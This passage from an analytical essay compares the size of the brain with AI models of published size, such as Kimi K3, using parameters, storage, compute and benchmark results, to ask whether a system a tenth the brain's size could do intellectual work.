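Leaving out the cerebellum and one hemisphere takes only a rough idea of what brain regions do, and would leave 44% to 48% of the synapses. Getting down to a tenth would mean cutting the remaining synapses by another factor of four to five, and knowing roughly what each region does is little help with that. Someone would have to know which neurons carry the same information, or which groups of neurons a simpler calculation could replace.

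In emulation, too, leaving out ion channels or individual spikes would save far more computation than removing nine-tenths of the brain, but only someone who knows they don't matter can safely leave them out.

Guessing can go wrong even in very small systems. Byrnes mentions a 1996 experiment in which the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial selection to configure a reprogrammable chip until it could tell two tones apart. A few parts of the chip had no wired path to the output, so they looked useless, but the circuit worked badly when Thompson disabled them. Selection had apparently used a physical effect that doesn't appear in a wiring diagram. Brains are also products of selection and may contain many parts like these.

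Engineers can shrink a system they don't understand. Distillation made the models of monkey neurons thousands of times smaller before anyone had looked at how the compact versions worked. But it needs a working original that can supply answers to millions of examples. For a whole brain, the original would be a full-sized emulation or a living person. The claim that a tenth of the brain could be enough therefore fits finding the algorithm much better than copying the brain, unless someone first makes a copy and then compresses it.

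A tenth isn't an especially ambitious target for the algorithmic approach. If Byrnes's hundredfold saving were right, a program could do all of the brain's work, including vision and movement, with far less than a tenth of its computation. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also quotes Paul Christiano, who finds it conceivable that something only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would do much better at both than people. A raven has about 2% as many neurons as a human. Nobody knows how to design the kind of brain Christiano describes.

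Every design might also need some minimum size. Good believed that a mechanical brain probably wouldn't be very useful until it came close to some critical size, but he didn't estimate what that size was.

### AI systems built without brain data

Engineers built today's AI systems with almost no detailed information about brains. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes what artificial networks leave out, including the many types of neuron and the complexity of their connections. The science historian Matthew Cobb told the magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". The computational neuroscientists it interviewed didn't see this as a failure, though they thought borrowing more from biology could make AI more efficient.

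These systems converse, write software and do mathematics, so a machine can do a great deal of intellectual work without a brain scan or a finished theory of the cortex. They also weaken one of Hanson's arguments. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* describes the brain as far more general than any artificial code, and attributes this to the long, resource-intensive search that produced its well-integrated circuits. Artificial systems have since become general enough that copying those circuits no longer looks like the only way to achieve that generality.

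Nobody has found the brain's algorithm. Successful AI systems use a training method that probably differs from the brain's in important ways, and they learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from theirs, and that people could understand it but haven't yet discovered it. The success of AI doesn't show whether that assumption is true.

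Engineers also didn't build language models by analysing intelligent activity in the way Good described. They understand how the models learn much better than what the models have learned, as Turing expected of a child machine's teacher. Human brains produced the training text, so language models are, in a loose sense, distilled from people, but without any access to their neurons.

AI has advanced faster than brain emulation, but this is only modest evidence about which route is easier. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take between 13 and 30 years to develop, if anyone managed it within a century. It took more than twice as long as his upper figure, so finding a good learning method was much harder than he expected. Emulation has progressed more slowly, and the most convincing whole-brain model in 2025 was of a fly. But the *State of Brain Emulation Report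 2025* counts fewer than 500 people working specifically on emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. If emulation had received as much effort, the gap might have been much smaller.

The success of AI is also compatible with almost any answer about how large a system human-level intelligence requires. The first way Byrnes lists that his low estimate could be wrong is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation, and make up for it with scale. A machine could then match people while using far more computation than the task requires, and its size would show only what was enough for its builders' method.

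## What artificial systems of known size show

A machine that does a task sets an upper limit on the size needed to do it. AI models of known size are therefore the most direct check on the claim. We know the size of open-weight models because their developers publish all the parameters.

### The largest models of published size

One of the largest artificial systems of known size is Kimi K3, from July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. For each token (a word or part of one), K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, so about 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total, are active.

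K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, about the same as the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.1%. It scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* gives the human baseline on BrowseComp as 29.2%. K3 scored only 42% on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, though none of the five models Moonshot compared it with did better.

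In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it scored 70% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. K3 had scored 56% with tools. Human experts score about 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, but nobody is an expert in every field the exam covers.

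GLM-5.2, a quarter of K3's size, does nearly as well as K3 on some tests and much worse on others. It has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). It scored 91.2% on GPQA but 13% on SWE-Marathon. Its smaller size may not explain the lower scores, since the two companies also trained their models differently.

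### Parameters, bits and operations

If one parameter counts as one synapse, *Kimi K2* (2025), with 10^12 parameters, is 1% the size of a brain with 10^14 synapses. Its successor, K3, is 2.8% the size of that brain, or 0.3% if the brain has 10^15 synapses. A tenth of the brain would have at least 10^13 synapses, which is more than three times K3's parameter count.

But one parameter might do the work of many synapses. A synapse works only between two neurons, whereas a model applies the same parameters to every token in a text. Each token also passes through K3's 93 layers in turn, so at 60 tokens a second the model takes about 5,600 successive steps each second, while the brain has time for perhaps a hundred.

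Other differences favour the synapse. It can strengthen for a few seconds and then fade, whereas a parameter normally stays fixed once training ends. A synapse also holds information in which neurons it connects, in addition to how strongly it connects them.

Comparing bits avoids some of these problems. K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter. A brain's 10^14 synapses could hold 24 to 43 terabytes, so K3 is about 4% to 7% of that size. Recording which neuron each synapse connects to would add 450 terabytes to the brain's total and reduce K3's share to about 0.3%, though much of that wiring may be random.

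A system may have learned far less than it has room to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites measurements of 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate K3 could hold 0.7 to 1.3 terabytes, though the upper figure is probably too high for parameters stored in about four bits. Byrnes estimated that a person's brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, and later raised that limit to 100. So K3 is about a twentieth the size of a brain if we count what synapses could hold, but at least seven times the size of one if we count what a person has learned.

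A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token. By that rule, K3 performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 60 tokens a second.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Whole brain | K3 compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters or synapses | 2.8 × 10^12 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.3% to 2.8% |
| Storage capacity | 1.56 terabytes | 24 to 43 terabytes | 4% to 7% |
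| Knowledge, using Byrnes's limits for people | 0.7 to 1.3 terabytes | 0.01 to 0.1 terabytes | 7 to 130 times as much |
| Speed, using Carlsmith's preferred figure | 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | about 1% |

The last row depends on which estimate of the brain's speed is right. K3 would be slightly faster than the brain if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and about 8,000 times slower if the brain runs at the top of that range.

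Comparing speeds also leaves out how much work a task takes, and current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If K3 writes 50,000 tokens to solve a hard science problem, it performs about 10^16 operations. The brain of a person who spends half an hour on the same problem performs 1.8 × 10^18 by Carlsmith's figure, so K3 still needs less than 1% as many.

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 operations in 30 years. So although Kimi K2 runs on around a hundredth of the brain's computation, training it may have taken three times as much computation as a person needs to reach working age.

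### Language, vision and hearing compared with the cortex

In 2022 a machine-learning researcher compared individual areas of the cortex with the AI models of the time. The researcher assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron and counted each synapse as one parameter. The last column of the table shows the results for a total of 10^14 synapses in the whole cortex instead.

| Ability | Cortex, 2022 estimate | AI model in 2022 | Cortex, with 10^14 synapses |
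|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 400 to 700 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | 6 trillion |
| Vision | 3 to 5 trillion | Stable Diffusion, 0.9 billion | 18 to 30 trillion |
| Hearing | 0.7 to 1 trillion | Whisper, 1.2 billion | 7 to 8 trillion |

It was partly luck that language models seemed to have roughly human abilities when they seemed to have reached the size of the brain's language areas. The estimate gave those areas 6% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or nearly a billion, which would mean almost a trillion parameters. Lennie's average of 17,500 synapses per neuron would make every figure for the cortex much larger still.

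Artificial systems for vision and hearing were much smaller than the comparison with the brain predicted. Whisper, a speech recogniser, had less than 1% of the predicted parameters but transcribed speech almost as well as people do. Image models were thousands of times smaller than the visual cortex, yet some were already very good. The researcher considered two explanations. Artificial vision might be more efficient than the brain's, or the brain might be doing a much harder job, such as making sense of continuous video.

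By 2026 a single model could handle both language and images. One such model, K3, has just under half as many parameters as the 6 trillion synapses listed for language in the last column. The part that first processes images has 401 million parameters, at most a 45,000th of the number of synapses in the visual cortex. The main network also processes the images, so the real difference is smaller. But these models still make their most elementary mistakes in vision, which suggests that the visual cortex does a harder job than the image models of 2022 did.

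### How quickly the required size has fallen

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI published the scores and sizes of dozens of models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA, where guessing would get about 25%. Epoch lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size. Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, scored 30% with 8 billion parameters. Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, scored 61% with 4.2 billion parameters, about 1/430 of GPT-4's listed size.

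Three models from Epoch's table, all with nearly the same score, show how fast the size fell within a single year:

| Date | Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33 billion | 62% |
| March 2025 | EXAONE-Deep-7.8B | 7.8 billion | 63% |
| August 2025 | Hunyuan-4B | 4.2 billion | 61% |

That is a nearly eightfold reduction in under seven months. The longer trend is slower. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that, averaged over five tests, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model a tenth of the size matches a larger model's performance about 11 months later.

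Models continued to improve in 2026 without getting larger. Li compared open models released up to June 2026 and found that GPQA scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. K3.1 Pro scored higher than K3 on Humanity's Last Exam without any extra parameters. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters that does about as well as the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a test of Korean office work.

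Some of this progress is narrower than it looks. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The developers of Solar Open 2 built training exercises for office work, and the model then scored 86.8 on the office-work test, up from its predecessor's 3.4. That is a real gain in a useful skill, but it doesn't mean the model equals one six times its size at everything else.

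Even so, the trend is some evidence against current models being close to the smallest possible size for their performance. GPT-4 had far more parameters than its score required, and nobody knew how many were unnecessary until smaller models matched that score. K3 could be just as oversized.

### What very small models lose

Small models have caught up with larger ones much more in reasoning than in knowledge. Hunyuan-4B matches the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA, but on MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, it scores 52% and the DeepSeek model scores 74%. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model released in May 2025 scored about as well as the larger one on both tests, so this gap isn't inevitable at slightly larger sizes.

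Li tested how factual knowledge varies with model size, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The questions asked for facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the year a museum opened. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, a model with a tenth of another's parameters scored about 16 percentage points lower. The gap was 7 points at the easiest level and 30 at the middle one.

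Newer models scored no higher on knowledge than older ones of the same size. If knowledge had followed the same trend as reasoning, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month, but the measured rise was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Li argues that this is because better methods can make reasoning more compact but cannot reduce the number of bits a fact takes up. Picking one year between 1500 and 2025, for example, takes about nine bits.

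Thinking for longer doesn't make up for missing facts either. Li compared 30 models with versions that reason before answering, and the reasoning versions scored only 2.3 points higher on average. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number active for each token. K3's 104 billion active parameters therefore indicate how much it computes, but they are a poor guide to how much knowledge it stores.

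This loss is less of an obstacle to human-level intelligence in a small mind than it looks from the scores, since most people don't know when a given museum opened either. At 2 bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model can store about a gigabyte of knowledge, which matches Byrnes's estimate for a person's knowledge of language and facts. The model could look up other facts, as people do.

A small model that passes a hard science test can still be a much weaker assistant for practical work. Tom's Hardware describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, based on data up to September 2026. The best open model that fits on one graphics chip scored 40 on a broad index of abilities, 23 points below the top model.

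A large model can need a lot of hardware even when it does little computing. One conversation with K3 at 60 tokens a second uses less than 1% of an H100's peak speed, but the model's file would fill the memory of 20 H100s. Companies share that hardware among many users by serving them all at once from the same copy. K3's stored knowledge is the main obstacle to running it on a single small machine, and Li's results suggest that it is also the part that shrinks least.

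### Models of unknown size

Most of the strongest models are closed, and their developers don't publish parameter counts. Li estimated the counts from the models' rare-fact scores. The estimates were about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90% interval 1.5 to 15 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11 trillion). The highest upper limit, for GPT-5.5 Pro, was 17 trillion, or 17% of 10^14 synapses.

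These estimates are rough, partly because there are only two models of known size above a trillion parameters to calibrate them against. They also understate the size of models that decline to answer when unsure, which is probably why they put Claude Opus 4.8 at just 236 billion parameters. They don't cover the newest closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

This gap in the evidence is largest for the most impressive achievements. AI has now helped to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but the model was closed, so we can't say how many parameters it had. The gap is smaller for more ordinary work, because an open model, whose size is known, usually catches up soon. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

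### More reading than a lifetime allows

Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10 billion words. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times that number. Solar Open 2 is a much smaller model but was still trained on 10 trillion.

AI models have fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, and learning from far more text could explain part of that difference. If the brain's extra synapses help people learn from so little text, a machine with a tenth as many synapses as the brain might do well only when it can read a thousand times more than a person. But people also get information that models lack, from their senses and from testing their guesses on the world, so counting words exaggerates the difference in data.

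The amount of text a model was trained on doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run it, because they can copy the trained model. But we can infer little from K3's size about how small a machine could be if it had to learn from one lifetime's experience.

### Hard exams and easy pictures

Models that do well on graduate-level science still fail at things most people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if they got it right on every repeated attempt and every close variant. The top score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*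 (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use. The share of visual errors also depends on how many of the questions have pictures.

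Other tests show the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on visual puzzles by cause. Of these, 53% were failures of perception, 41% were failures to infer something the picture doesn't directly show, and only 5% were failures of abstract reasoning. On 62% of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each failed all three attempts. Their developers trained them separately, so the shared failures probably come from something the models have in common rather than from one company's mistake.

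People are better than vision language models at some visual tasks but not all. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), 30 people averaged 70% on 13 tasks, and the best model averaged 51.5%. People scored 93% on one task where no model got above 7.2%, but on another task people scored 63% and one model scored 90%.

This pattern fits the claim, because these models are weakest at vision, and a system for intellectual work is supposed to leave out most of vision. If the visual cortex takes up 18% to 30% of the cortex because seeing is hard, we would expect a system much smaller than the brain to reason well before it sees well. The pattern could also come from the training data, which contain far more explanations of science than descriptions of visual details, such as which mugs are steaming.

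### Which part of the brain's work the models do

Models of known size already do a large share of intellectual work, including answering expert questions, finding information, programming and much office work. They may do it quite differently from the brain. This doesn't matter if the aim is to match performance, but it does matter for Shiller's estimate, which is about minds. A high score on a science test is weak evidence that a system has stable goals or a coherent personality.

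Some results also depend on software and documents outside the model's parameters. K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scores 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam by itself and 56% with tools. People also use libraries and calculators that aren't counted in the size of the brain, but the comparison is fair only if both sides have such tools.

The models do worse on long tasks than on exams. K3.1 Pro completes 43% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with computers. Claude Opus 5.5, which is closed and possibly larger, completes 42.6%, so those differences don't seem to help much. An employee who failed more than half of their longer assignments would not keep the job, even with excellent exam results. But the tasks are meant to be difficult, and most people would fail many of them too.

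K3 may differ most from the association cortex in how it learns. It can take in about a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words, and use any of them. But its parameters don't change as it works, so it loses whatever no longer fits unless it has saved a note somewhere. After five years in a job, a person's brain does the job differently. To get the same effect with K3, engineers would have to train it further, which takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, plus extra memory during training. A model that learned continuously would therefore be a larger system than the one in the table, although it might have no more parameters.
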